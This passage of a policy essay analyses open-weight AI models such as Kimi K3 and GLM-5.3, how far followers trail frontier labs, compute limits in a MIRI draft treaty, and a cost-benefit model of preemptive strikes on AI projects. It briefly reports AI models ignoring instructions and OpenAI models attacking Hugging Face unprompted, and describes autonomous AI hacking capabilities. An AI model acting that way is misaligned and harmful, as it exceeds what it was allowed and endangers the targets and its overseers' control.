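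The reassurance from the K3 tests lasted about two months. On 17 September CAISI judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking, and Fasano and colleagues found that it could build complete attacks on its own, as Claude Mythos Preview could. Five months earlier, Anthropic had given Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. The release of GLM-5.3 ended their head start by making a comparable model available to everyone.

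Anthropic has a commercial interest in making a free competitor look dangerous, but other testers also found GLM-5.3 unusually strong. In tests by the security firm Irregular, it completed three of 13 complex attack scenarios at least once. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), this was Irregular's best result for any openly available model, though GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models. In separate tests, it also repeatedly ignored instructions, which is a problem even for users who mean no harm.

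Attackers already use Chinese models. In late September and early October, hackers broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. The House Homeland Security Committee cites public reports that the attacker used a Chinese open-source AI hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. If the attacker used DeepSeek's own service, the company could have cut off the account, but nobody could have cut off access to a downloaded copy.

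### Large hosts and private copies

K3 is too big for an ordinary laptop or desktop. Froman and McGuire, of the Council on Foreign Relations, note that it has to run on advanced chips in data centres, and that American companies make almost all of those chips. Most users will therefore rent K3 from a company that hosts it, and a government can regulate hosts by requiring them to identify their customers, screen requests for signs of an attack or stop offering a particular model.

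Moonshot also keeps a little control over hosts. TechInformed reports that K3's licence requires large businesses that sell access to the model to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot. Organisations that use K3 only internally are exempt. A licence mainly restrains companies that Moonshot could find and sue, so it would not deter a criminal group.

A government, a medium-sized company or a successful ransomware gang can afford to run K3 privately, though most individuals cannot. The model has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up 1.4 terabytes at four bits each. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so K3 needs at least 18 of them to hold the weights. At $30,000 a chip, that costs about $540,000.

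Regulating hosts would therefore keep out many casual misusers but few determined ones. It would keep out fewer of both over time, because someone who has K3 can use its answers to train a smaller model that runs on a cheaper machine, and then publish it.

### The dispute over restrictions

During the week of K3's release, American officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July a group of technology companies published Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter against "premature restrictions" on open models. Froman and McGuire count 25 companies at first, and Microsoft later counted more than 270 signatories. Google and OpenAI, which mostly sell closed models, joined over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Anthropic did not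 sign.

The signatories argue that open weights let start-ups and universities build on advanced models without training their own, keep prices down, and keep customers from depending on one supplier. They accept that a developer loses control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they think attackers will have advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of comparable strength. They add that closed models can also fail or leak, and that if everyone relied on a few of them, a problem with one could have widespread effects.

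There is at least one good example of an open model helping defenders. In July, OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone directing them to. Shen (2026) reports in *China’s Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue* that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open model, to contain the attack. But Hugging Face has expert staff and plenty of computing power. By the official assessment, the companies that K3 could break into are small and poorly defended. They are unlikely to be running their own AI defenders.

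Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied in a statement that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He argues that banning American businesses from using them would protect companies like Anthropic from competition without making anyone safer, because the people who would misuse a model are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He wants to keep advanced chips out of China, crack down on large-scale distillation, and require safety tests before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Such testing would work only if China took part, and Amodei thinks it might, at least on biological weapons.

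Amodei and the signatories disagree most clearly about whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei doubts it, mainly because of biology. A capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years even when everything goes well. In computer security the balance is closer, because a defender can use the same model to find a flaw and repair it. It is therefore too broad to claim that openness generally favours either defence or attack.

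They also disagree about when to act. The signatories want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". That would be sensible for a product that its maker can withdraw, but published weights cannot be recalled, so a government that waits for proof of harm may never have a chance to prevent it. Testing before release gives a government evidence while it can still act, although tests may miss abilities that users discover later.

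Commercial interests only partly explain who takes which side. Many signatories sell chips or cloud services, or build products on open models, so they gain when open models spread. Anthropic gains if customers pay for closed models. But Google and OpenAI signed a letter that seems to help their competitors. The political argument is mostly about China, and Froman and McGuire say that nobody in Washington is pushing to ban open-weight models as such.

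*China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (Williams, Center for Strategic and International Studies, 2026) argues that America's bet on frontier models could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative. In November, the Republican chairmen of the two House committees gave examples of this shift, drawn from what companies had told them (IANS, *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI*, 2026). Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models to help handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models and estimates that it could take six months to replace one that is embedded in a larger system.

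Both companies said they had paid the Chinese developers nothing. Spending figures are therefore a poor guide to how many companies use these models, and a government that wanted a list of holders would have to ask each company. People also rename copies as they adapt them and build them into other products. The committees compare the models with the Chinese company Huawei's network equipment, which Congress had to set up a $5 billion programme to remove. They warn that removing Chinese models later would likewise take years and cost billions, as reported by Smalley (2026) in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*.

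Airbnb's use of a model for customer service matters for coercion, even though it endangers no one and Airbnb would obey a court order, because each company that builds a model into its business makes any later restriction more disruptive. The committees' main remedy is a national effort to produce American models that companies can download and adapt. This would reduce dependence on China, but if the American models were as capable as the Chinese ones, it would also add to the number of strong models that nobody can recall.

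### What one copy can do

Whether coercion can still prevent a harm after a model's weights are released depends largely on how much computing power the harm requires. Giving advice requires very little. If a released model could guide an amateur through making a pathogen, one private copy running slowly would be enough, and a government could not prevent that by acting against the developer. The amateur would still need laboratory materials. Adler allows that these may be a bigger obstacle than knowledge, and a government can still control who buys them.

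The K3 results suggest that hacking poorly defended targets also takes little computing power. An attacker who wants to hit thousands of companies at once needs many more chips, and will probably have to rent them from a host that may notice. But K3 built no full exploit for Chrome, a well-defended target, in 41 tasks, and more copies of K3 might not have managed it either. GLM-5.3 shows how soon a stronger open model can arrive.

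Other dangers still require a large site, including training a stronger frontier model and the one that worries Amodei most, an authoritarian government using AI to gain lasting military superiority. Amodei thinks the most dangerous model of this kind may be one that a state trains in secret and gives only to its army, so open release would do little to change that danger. Froman and McGuire report a White House claim that Moonshot trained K3 on banned American chips in Thailand. If so, a government could still slow K3's successor by targeting those chips.

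Automated AI research falls in between, because a published model could do it without a training run. Hendrycks and colleagues' paper uses the example of 10,000 copies of an AI researcher working at once. Suppose a model of K3's size could do the job, and each set of 18 chips could run 50 copies. The project would need 3,600 chips, far fewer than frontier training takes, but they would draw about 5 megawatts and still be hard to hide. If better methods cut the computing needed to run an equally capable model threefold a year, a successor published two years later would need 400 chips for the same work, few enough to fit in a rented warehouse.

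## How far followers trail at the end of 2026

In 2022 Yudkowsky guessed that five other actors would be able to destroy the world two years after the first one could. Nobody can check that guess, but researchers can measure how long followers take to match the leaders' ordinary abilities. Most of their estimates for 2026 are between two and seven months. If this lag alone determined how long preemption remained possible, a government would have about two to seven months to act after a leader first showed a dangerous ability.

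### What the measurements compare

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days from when a closed model on public sale first reached a given score to when a developer published the weights of a model that matched it. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, 64 days after the release of Claude Fable 5.1, whose score it matched. Nobody had published a better open model by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Earlier flagship releases came out two to six months behind, including DeepSeek's R1 at 130 days.

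These scores come from the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. According to the company's *AI Trends*, the index uses item response theory, a statistical method also used in designing exams. The method estimates the difficulty of each test and the ability of each model together, so researchers can compare models that took different tests.

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* also puts many benchmarks on one scale. On that scale, Epoch AI finds that Chinese models, open or closed, have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a gap ranging from four months to 14. Individual scores are uncertain. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, from September 2025, scored 145, with a confidence interval from 140 to 153. The low end is below the score of OpenAI's o3-mini, which was almost eight months older, and the high end is above that of GPT-5, which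 was seven weeks older.

In July, the blog post *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) placed Kimi K3 4.4 to 5.3 months behind the frontier on Epoch AI's scale. The post also distinguishes two kinds of gap. The backward-looking gap is the time since the leader was where the follower is now. The forward-looking gap is the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present level, and it is the one a government worried about a new capability needs to know. The two are equal if both developers improve at the same speed, and the forward-looking gap is longer if the follower is slower.

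scaling01 extended past trends and expected Moonshot and Zhipu to match Claude Mythos Preview in late December 2026, more than eight months after Anthropic announced it in April. Moonshot may have matched it sooner. The blogger rates Claude Fable 5 almost level with Mythos Preview, and on Raschka's data Moonshot's K3.1 Pro had passed Fable 5 by 4 November. That would be a lag of about seven months, although the two comparisons use different scales.

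None of these scales measures a dangerous skill directly. In July, Britain's AISI did so for hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* On 70 short tasks, each testing one skill, such as breaking a cipher, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months before it. In the 32-step attack on a simulated company network, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI therefore puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for open models released between January and September 2025.

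Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that open models trail closed ones by 4.4 months, based on trend lines from Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser. Mozilla used data from METR, a nonprofit that estimates the length of the tasks an AI model can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a person. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has described Mozilla's report as partly advocacy, but Epoch AI also estimates the gap at about four months.

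SemiAnalysis instead measured how long open models took to match the closed model that began each new phase of AI. Open models took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's first reasoning model. They took 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5 and six months to match GPT-5.2, the first agents that could reliably carry out long tasks on a computer. SemiAnalysis concludes that the time halves with each phase, but it has data on only three phases.

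| Source | Follower and leader | Scale | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Best open model and best closed one, December 2026 | Progress Index | 93 days |
| Raschka | Best American open model and best closed one, December 2026 | Progress Index | 177 days |
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models since 2023 | Epoch Capabilities Index | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3 and American models, July 2026 | Epoch Capabilities Index | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
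| AISI | Two open models and closed ones, mid-2026 | Hacking tests | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | Open and closed models, September 2026 | Length of task completed | 4.4 months |
| SemiAnalysis | Open models and the first reliable agents | Benchmarks of agents' work | 4.8 to 6 months |

### Why the answers differ

The choice of tests can change the estimated lag several-fold. In the week K3 was announced, scaling01 found it 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on Artificial Analysis's other scale, the Intelligence Index, compared with 4.4 to 5.3 months on Epoch AI's scale. Agent tasks and short coding problems, at which K3 was strong, made up 58 percent of the Intelligence Index. On Epoch AI's research mathematics benchmark, K3 did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

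Developers can also train a model on tasks that closely imitate a public test. K3 scored higher than Fable 5 on the benchmarks SemiAnalysis selected, but SemiAnalysis's staff still preferred Fable for daily work. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, suspected that K3's unevenness came from this kind of tuning (Clark, in *Import AI 465*).

In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt its Intelligence Index so that 60 percent of it rests on tests whose questions or answers developers cannot see. The gap between the leader and the best open-weight model grew from three points to 12. Familiarity with public tests probably explains part of the change, but the company also added new, harder tasks, so familiarity may not explain all of it. The 12-point gap counts K3.1 Pro as open-weight, though its weights were not yet out. The best model that people could already download scored 32, compared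 with 58 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 36 for Anthropic's small model, Claude Haiku 5.5.

Zhipu's GLM-5.3, one of the models that scored 32, trailed Mythos Preview by only about five months in the ability to build complete attacks. A government that judged GLM-5.3 by its general score would have greatly underestimated its danger. The reverse can happen too, as with K3, which was close to the frontier on general tests but well behind in hacking.

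Testers may also miss some of what a model can do. AISI did not adapt its methods to the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 stopped partway through the network because the next step was too hard or because the model could not keep a long plan going. If planning was the problem, an attacker with better supporting software might get further with the same model. The true lag in hacking may therefore be shorter than four to seven months.

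Leaders' unreleased models make the true lag longer. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before OpenAI released it. SemiAnalysis estimates that Anthropic held Mythos for about 114 days before releasing Fable 5, assuming that training ended in mid-February. If P is the lag between public releases, and the leader and the follower wait D and d days between finishing a model and releasing it, the lag between the finished models is

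P + D − d

K3.1 Pro came out 64 days after Fable 5.1. If Anthropic had held Fable 5.1 before release for as long as it held Mythos, the true lag would be 178 days, minus the time Moonshot had K3.1 Pro before publishing it. A government could use the extra time if it had inspectors inside the leading companies, but not if it learned of new models from press releases.

### Whether the lag will grow

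In late November, several reports suggested that Chinese developers were about to fall further behind. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gives a forecast that the gap could reach nine months because of export controls and the crackdown on distillation.

Most of the evidence is about delayed releases. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Zhipu missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, partly because American companies had become better at blocking distillation. Since 19 November, American rules have also required licences for renting large amounts of advanced American computing power to Chinese companies in overseas data centres, which could delay the model until 2027. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or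 more if it loses all its overseas computing. Tencent has also postponed its next model, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026).

Longer intervals between releases increase the lag even if each new model is as close to the frontier as the last. If every major Moonshot model arrived 64 days behind the frontier and nobody else published a better open model, the lag just before the next release would be about eight months with a six-month interval and 14 months with a one-year interval.

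Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* estimates that strict enforcement of American controls would double the gap in computing power between United States and Chinese firms in 2027, from sixfold to twelvefold. Under the formula for a project's wait, doubling the shortage adds about 7.6 months at g = 3, 3.6 months at g = 10 and two months at g = 60. Adding 3.6 months to a lag of four or five months gives about eight or nine months, close to the forecast Ahmed reports. This is only a rough check, because Rhodium compares all the computing power in each country rather than the largest training runs. Rhodium also thinks strict enforcement is less likely than a muddled compromise.

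The lag has both grown and shrunk in the past. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by yaroslavvb, found that it ranged from 2.2 to 9.8 months among the 23 open models that each set a new open record on an earlier version of the Intelligence Index. A nine-month lag would be long by recent standards but not unprecedented.

### Why lag is not the window

Follower lag is the time between the leader's success and the first follower's. Even a perfect measurement of it would not give the length of the window, which starts when governments have recognised the danger and agreed to act, and ends when too many actors are capable.

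In both cases below, a follower matches the leader six months after the leader finished its model, and immediately publishes its own weights. We assume that one private copy is enough to do the harm.

| Event | Early warning | Late warning |
|---|---|---|
| Leader finishes the model | 1 January | 1 January |
| Leader puts it on sale | 1 February | 1 April |
| Testers demonstrate the danger | 1 March | 1 June |
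| Governments agree to act | 1 May | 1 August |
| Follower publishes an equal model | 1 July | 1 July |
| Time left to act | Two months | None |

With an early warning, everything that follows the decision has to fit into two months, including legal orders, appeals and any negotiation with a foreign government. With a late warning, governments agree a month after the weights are out. The lag measured from public releases would be five months in the first case and three in the second, but it would be impossible to tell from either figure whether there had been time to act.

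The window can also be longer than the lag. If the first follower keeps its weights on its own servers, it is only one more project to stop. If governments can deal with five capable projects and the sixth appears on 1 December, they have seven months after the early warning and four after the late one. The date of the first follower matters most when that follower publishes its weights, as Moonshot did with K3.1 Pro.

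Coercion would change the lag. The measurements above all describe followers while the leaders are still advancing and selling access to their models. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, argue that the important question for anyone who wants American companies to slow down is how large the gap would be if they did. They list distillation, smuggled chips, spying and the help that American models give researchers among the American sources of Chinese progress.

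If a government halted the leading American projects and cut off access to their models, a follower would lose some of the help it gets from them, but the leaders would stop advancing. Suppose the follower is three months behind at its present speed and half of its progress depends on American sources. It would then need six months to catch up. If it needed no American help, it would catch up in three months, erasing the leaders' whole advantage.

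### Developers close to the frontier

We can roughly count the developers within six or twelve months of the public frontier by checking which older models each one can match. On 3 December 2026, a developer is within six months if it has a public model as good as the best one on sale in early June 2026, and within twelve if its public model matches the best from early December 2025.

| Developer | Country | Evidence | Within |
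|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | Leads the Progress Index | 6 months |
| OpenAI | US | Scored 57 on the Intelligence Index, a point below the leader | 6 months |
| Google | US | Scored 50, above K3.1 Pro's 46 | 6 months |
| Moonshot | China | 93 days behind | 6 months |
| Amazon | US | 177 days behind | 6 months |
| Meta | US | Fourth in a ranking by users' votes | 6 months, probably |
| Zhipu | China | GLM-5.2 matched a model now nine months old | 12 months |
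| DeepSeek | China | V4 Pro matched a model now nine and a half months old | 12 months |
| Xiaomi | China | Narrowly beat V4 Pro in April | 12 months |
| Alibaba | China | Close to K3 in users' votes | 12 months, probably |

Meta's and Alibaba's places are less certain because they rest on Arena, a website where people vote between anonymous answers. 凤凰网's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) reports that Meta's model ranked above Anthropic's best on Arena for 16 to 22 November. According to the page, the votes reflect what users like and not what a model can do. K3.1 Pro ranked seven places below the older K3, although it leads K3 on Raschka's scale.

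The ages for Zhipu and DeepSeek come from yaroslavvb's figures, and Xiaomi's place comes from Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). All of them predate the October change to the Intelligence Index, and some of these developers might be more than a year behind on the newer private tests.

On this evidence, five or six developers are within six months of the public frontier and nine or ten are within twelve. The true numbers are probably higher, because several large companies lack a recent score on the same scales. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, sees the American frontier as a contest between three companies but thinks dozens of Chinese companies make competitive models, including ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei. The food-delivery company Meituan released one in June that it had trained entirely on Chinese chips.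 Gul's evidence is partly about popularity, which also depends on price, so "competitive" may not mean within a year of the frontier. xAI is another likely addition to the count.

American courts can reach all five American developers in the table but none of the five Chinese ones. Washington could therefore order most of the developers trailing by six months or less to stop, but only about half of those trailing by twelve months or less. The count leaves out holders, who since 4 November have included anyone with enough chips to run K3.1 Pro.

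## Whether a closing window justifies acting earlier

A government that waits for proof before stopping a dangerous project may have two months or no time at all to act. People who conclude that it should act sooner want it to act on incomplete evidence.

The best argument for acting early is the one for testing a model before its release, applied to whole projects. A government can lift an order that stopped a harmless project, but it may not be able to contain the result of a dangerous one once a hundred actors have it. Nobody can see that point of no return in advance, so a government can't plan to act just before it. Barnett therefore advises governments to act early to keep their options open, rather than wait for clearer signals that may come too late.

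A clear signal may never come. If somebody used AI to help design a virus and it spread, showing that AI had helped would be even harder than finding where COVID-19 came from, which scientists still have not settled. A government might even respond by spending more on AI to develop vaccines. Cyberattacks could get worse so gradually that people get used to them, and no single attack changes their minds.

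Scher and colleagues add that waiting could make later limits harder to enforce. They thought secret state facilities probably did not exist in 2025, but expect them to become more likely as governments realise how AI could increase their power.

These are good reasons to do something early, but "acting early" can mean three different things. A government can strike a particular project, by sabotage or with weapons, before it is sure the project is dangerous. It can impose binding limits that forbid a whole class of projects, whoever runs them. Or it can prepare, by building the means to impose limits later while forbidding almost nothing now. A government can't undo a strike. It can lift limits, though the projects won't get back the time they lost, and if it prepares for a danger that never comes, it has mostly wasted some money and effort.

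### Binding limits in the MIRI draft

Scher, Barnett and colleagues drafted a binding agreement that would prohibit any new training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Training DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, so developers could not legally train another model with that much compute. The limit is deliberately low because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs, and setting it too high could be disastrous.

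Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Kimi K3 needs at least 18 H100s, so a company running it on its own premises would have to move it to a monitored data centre, where the company could keep using it.

A limit on compute gets weaker as methods improve. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, then after about 15 months a developer could match R1 without breaking the limit. So the draft also restricts research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or help people evade the monitors. Scher and colleagues say such restrictions are normally a bad idea, but they see no other way to make a long halt work. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, so governments could check on them through interviews, intelligence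 and whistleblowers. Inspectors would also check the methods used in medium-sized training runs, since an unfamiliar method would suggest that someone had done forbidden research.

The United States and China would lead the agreement, and other countries would join over time. Members would keep chips and chipmaking equipment from countries that stayed out. If a country still worked towards superintelligence, members would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could go on to disrupt the project.

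The plan therefore still includes force, but the members would need a different kind of evidence to use it. They would have to show only that somebody had broken a public rule, for instance by keeping 500 chips in an unmonitored warehouse, and not that a particular model was dangerous. Inspectors can establish a violation much more easily than a danger. Many of the people who break such a rule would be harmless, but they would have had fair warning, unlike the owner of a project that a government attacks on suspicion.

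Scher and colleagues admit that the drawbacks are serious. Countries would give up the benefits of better AI, perhaps for decades, and the United States would give up its lead. Inspections could expose secrets, and industry and financial markets would lose money. Governments could also misuse the power to track chips and researchers. But Scher and colleagues think the present course carries a greater risk of tyranny, because a private company that built a controllable superintelligence might leave it in the hands of one to ten people.

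The draft can also look too lenient because it lets countries keep their chips, so a government that withdrew could start training quickly and leave others little time to respond. If countries dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a defector might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues accept the shorter warning so that people can keep using existing AI.

In 2025 they judged that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough to sign the full agreement. They therefore propose reaching it in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures that governments might accept sooner.

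### Barnett's preparations

Barnett's recommendations forbid much less than the agreement would. Governments would find out who has AI chips, at home and abroad, and require new chips to report their location securely before they will work. They would stop chipmaking equipment from going to countries unlikely to accept inspections later. They would fund research on devices that can distinguish training from inference and withstand tampering by a state, or require manufacturers to develop them. They would also audit AI developers, interview their staff and follow progress abroad.

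Diplomacy would start with exchanges of information. The United States and China could tell each other where their main data centres are and how capable their unreleased models have become. Barnett expects this to build some trust and help both sides judge when they need to act. But each country could also use the other's list of data centres to choose targets, so a country that expects an attack may leave its most important sites off the list.

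Most of this would be useful even if no government ever wanted a halt. Barnett points out that governments need much the same machinery to slow AI development, or to make developers use certain safety techniques, as to stop it. The machinery is less useful to a government content to rely on lawsuits and company reports, which do not require close monitoring of chips.

Preparation only partly answers Barnett's argument about points of no return. It can keep chips traceable and supply chains concentrated, which makes later limits practical. But while governments are registering chips, researchers keep improving their methods, and a company may train a dangerous model that nobody can reliably delete. If nobody can tell how close that is, governments might finish preparing too late. In its strongest form, the argument also supports imposing limits now, and the main reason to stop at preparation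 is that limits would require giving up much more.

### A model of acting now or waiting

A simple calculation shows how much a closing window should affect the decision to strike. Let q be the chance that a project is dangerous, H the harm a dangerous project will do if nobody stops it, and c the harm done by acting against it. Let p1 be the chance that acting now succeeds, and p2 the chance that acting later does. Assume for now that waiting reveals in time whether the project is dangerous.

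A government that acts now pays c whether or not the project is dangerous, and still suffers the harm if the project is dangerous and the action fails. Its expected loss is

c + q(1 − p1)H

A government that waits pays c only if the project turns out to be dangerous, but has a smaller chance of success. Its expected loss is

q[c + (1 − p2)H]

Acting now is better when the first amount is smaller than the second, which is when

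q > c / (c + (p1 − p2)H)

The value of q must exceed the right-hand side. In the table, H = 100, c = 10 and p1 = 0.8, so the loss from acting is a tenth of the harm it might prevent.

| Chance of success later (p2) | How likely the danger must be to justify acting now |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | Never better than waiting |
| 0.6 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 20% |
| 0.2 | 14% |
| 0.1 or less | 12.5% |

If the window is not closing, p2 equals p1 and the government should wait, because waiting loses nothing and may show that the project is harmless. As p2 falls, the bar for acting now falls too, but only to c/(p1·H), or 12.5 percent here. At that point a later attempt is no longer worth its cost, so the government is choosing between acting now and never acting, and acting now must still be worth its cost.

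A government that only just meets the threshold for acting early will usually be acting against a harmless project. Suppose there are 100 projects, each with a 15 percent chance of being dangerous, and p2 = 0.2. If the government acts against all of them now, it hits 85 harmless projects and stops 12 of the 15 dangerous ones, compared with three if it waits. The nine extra successes prevent 900 units of harm, and the 85 mistakes cause 850. Acting now does slightly better, but the government would have trouble defending it to the owners of the 85 projects or to the countries that hosted them.

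The answer depends heavily on H. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction would be unacceptable in any other field, though that figure describes future AI as a whole, not any single project. If we raise H from 100 to 1,000 and keep the other numbers the same, the lowest possible bar for acting drops from 12.5 to 1.25 percent. Almost 99 of every 100 actions at that bar would hit harmless projects. Nobody can reliably tell a project with a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe from one with a 0.1 percent chance, so a government that reasons this way could justify attacking nearly anyone.

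### Weak evidence

The model assumes that a government which waits will learn the truth in time. Barnett's main point is that it may not. If the truth comes out in time only with probability r, and the government otherwise does nothing, the bar becomes

c / (p1·H − r(p2·H − c))

With p2 = 0.6, the bar for acting early is 33 percent if a warning is certain, 18 percent if there is a 50 percent chance of one, and 12.5 percent if there is no chance. Barnett's doubts about warnings therefore considerably strengthen the case for early action when the window is closing slowly, but make little difference when it is closing fast, because the bar is then already near its minimum.

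Weak evidence also makes q unreliable. Suppose that one project in 50 is dangerous, and that an early test flags 90 percent of the dangerous projects but also 10 percent of the harmless ones. Because harmless projects are so much more common, a flagged project has about a 16 percent chance of being dangerous, just above the 14 percent threshold for p2 = 0.2. If a second test with the same error rates, but independent errors, also flags the project, the chance rises to 62 percent. Waiting a few weeks for another test could therefore spare most of the harmless projects that the first test flagged, if the window stays open that long.

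Nobody knows the error rates of real tests for catastrophic abilities, and two tests can easily share a flaw. A government also has reasons to believe the worst about a rival's projects.

### War and delay

For an attack on another great power's project, c has to include the risk of war. If an attack carries a 5 percent chance of a war as harmful as the catastrophe it is meant to prevent, c rises from 10 to 15, and the bar at p2 = 0.2 rises from 14 to 20 percent. A 20 percent chance of war raises the bar to 37.5 percent. If the chance of war is 70 percent, the government should not attack even if it is certain that the project is dangerous.

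Burdette and Demelash try to estimate this danger by asking what would push states towards a preventive attack. A later version of their paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, examines three scenarios and finds that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They think a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on artificial general intelligence than to stop somebody else from getting one. If so, the leading state would be the most tempted to strike early, and other countries would trust its motives least.

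MIRI asks why states do not already go beyond export controls and threaten or sabotage each other's AI projects. Leaders may think the danger is small or distant, or that the drawbacks of sabotage outweigh its benefits. Their restraint is weak evidence about the danger, but it suggests that they do not yet see a closing window as reason enough to act.

The model also treats success as permanent. A strike may only delay a project, and the delay is valuable if somebody uses it. Suppose a successful strike delays the project by two years, and there is a one in four chance that in that time states will agree on lasting limits or researchers will learn to build such systems safely. The strike then prevents a quarter as much harm on average, and the threshold for acting rises to 50 percent.

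### Targets that hide

Israel's attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor is the best-known example of an early strike that seemed to work. On 7 June 1981, eight Israeli F-16s destroyed the French-supplied reactor before it began operating, and Israel lost nobody. Kenneth Pollack, a former member of the US National Security Council, argues that the attack delayed Iraq just long enough to keep Saddam Hussein from ever getting a bomb. Reiter (2005), in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, disagrees, arguing that the reactor was bad at making plutonium and that French technicians and international inspectors would probably have noticed if Iraq had tried, after which France could have cut off the fuel. By Reiter's account, Saddam responded to the attack by expanding the nuclear programme from 400 scientists to 7,000 and moving it out of the inspectors' sight, and the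 KGB taught the Iraqis to disguise and disperse their facilities. Jeremy Tamsett, whose defence of the strike Reiter disputes, points out that Iraq had to turn from plutonium to enriching uranium and still had no bomb in 1991. Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, argues that the attack set off a secret weapons programme that had not existed before but forced it to take a harder and slower route, and that Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapon a decade later. History News Network's *Israel's Attack on Osiraq* concludes that the strike delayed Iraq without ending Saddam's search for a bomb, and that the Gulf War then interrupted the programme.

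The delay may therefore have mattered only because of a war that nobody could have predicted in 1981. A government that strikes an AI project cannot count on a similar event to end the project.

An AI developer could probably hide more quickly than Iraq did, at least if it still had its model. It could move copies of the weights to other countries and spread later training across small sites. Other developers would learn from the strike too. Suppose one of them is also building something dangerous and responds to the strike by hiding, which cuts the chance of stopping it from 60 to 40 percent. That adds 20 units of expected harm, twice the harm originally assumed for the strike. If a later strike would have the same effect, the bar at p2 = 0.2 rises to 37.5 percent, the same as with a 20 percent chance of war.

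Osirak also shows that a strike can destroy the means of gathering evidence. Inspectors and French technicians had been watching the reactor, but after the attack, the weapons work went on where they could not see it. A government that has inspectors or informants inside an AI project would lose them in a strike, along with its best chance of learning whether the project was dangerous.

### How the model treats limits and preparation

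In the same model, preparation is justified at a much lower q than an early strike. Suppose tracking chips costs one unit and raises the chance of later success from 0.2 to 0.6. If a warning is certain to come in time, preparation is worthwhile when q is above 2.5 percent, while a strike requires 14 percent. If the chance of a timely warning is only 50 percent, preparation requires a q above 5 percent, still well below the 12.5 percent minimum for a strike.

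Preparation also weakens the case for striking now, because it gives a government a better chance of stopping the project later. Once p2 has risen to 0.6, a government should strike now only if q is above 33 percent. People who worry most about a closing window therefore have reason to try to keep it open first, and to strike only if that fails.

The numbers are invented, and Barnett's "relatively small costs" could turn out higher. For example, a rule that steers small chip buyers towards large cloud companies makes those companies more powerful. A state that expects a ban may also respond to chip tracking by stockpiling, which lowers the chance of success later. Chip tracking also does little about a model that people can already download and run on a handful of chips.

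A government considering binding limits has to look at the whole field at once. If H is again 1,000, and the 10 percent chance of catastrophe from future AI that Scher and colleagues cite came equally from 20 projects, each would carry about half a percent. A strike on one of them would prevent four units of expected harm but cause ten, so it would not be worthwhile. Limits that covered all 20 and worked 60 percent of the time would prevent 60 units, so they would be worthwhile if the total losses they caused were smaller than that. People who expect AI to cure diseases soon will disagree with people who do not about whether decades without better AI would mean losses of more than 60 units.

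Governments could also lift limits once they had evidence that the danger was smaller than they feared. But a ban on large training runs would prevent researchers from learning what larger models are like. Scher and colleagues would therefore lift the limits mainly on other evidence, such as researchers' record of solving safety problems over several years and agreement among experts that their methods work.

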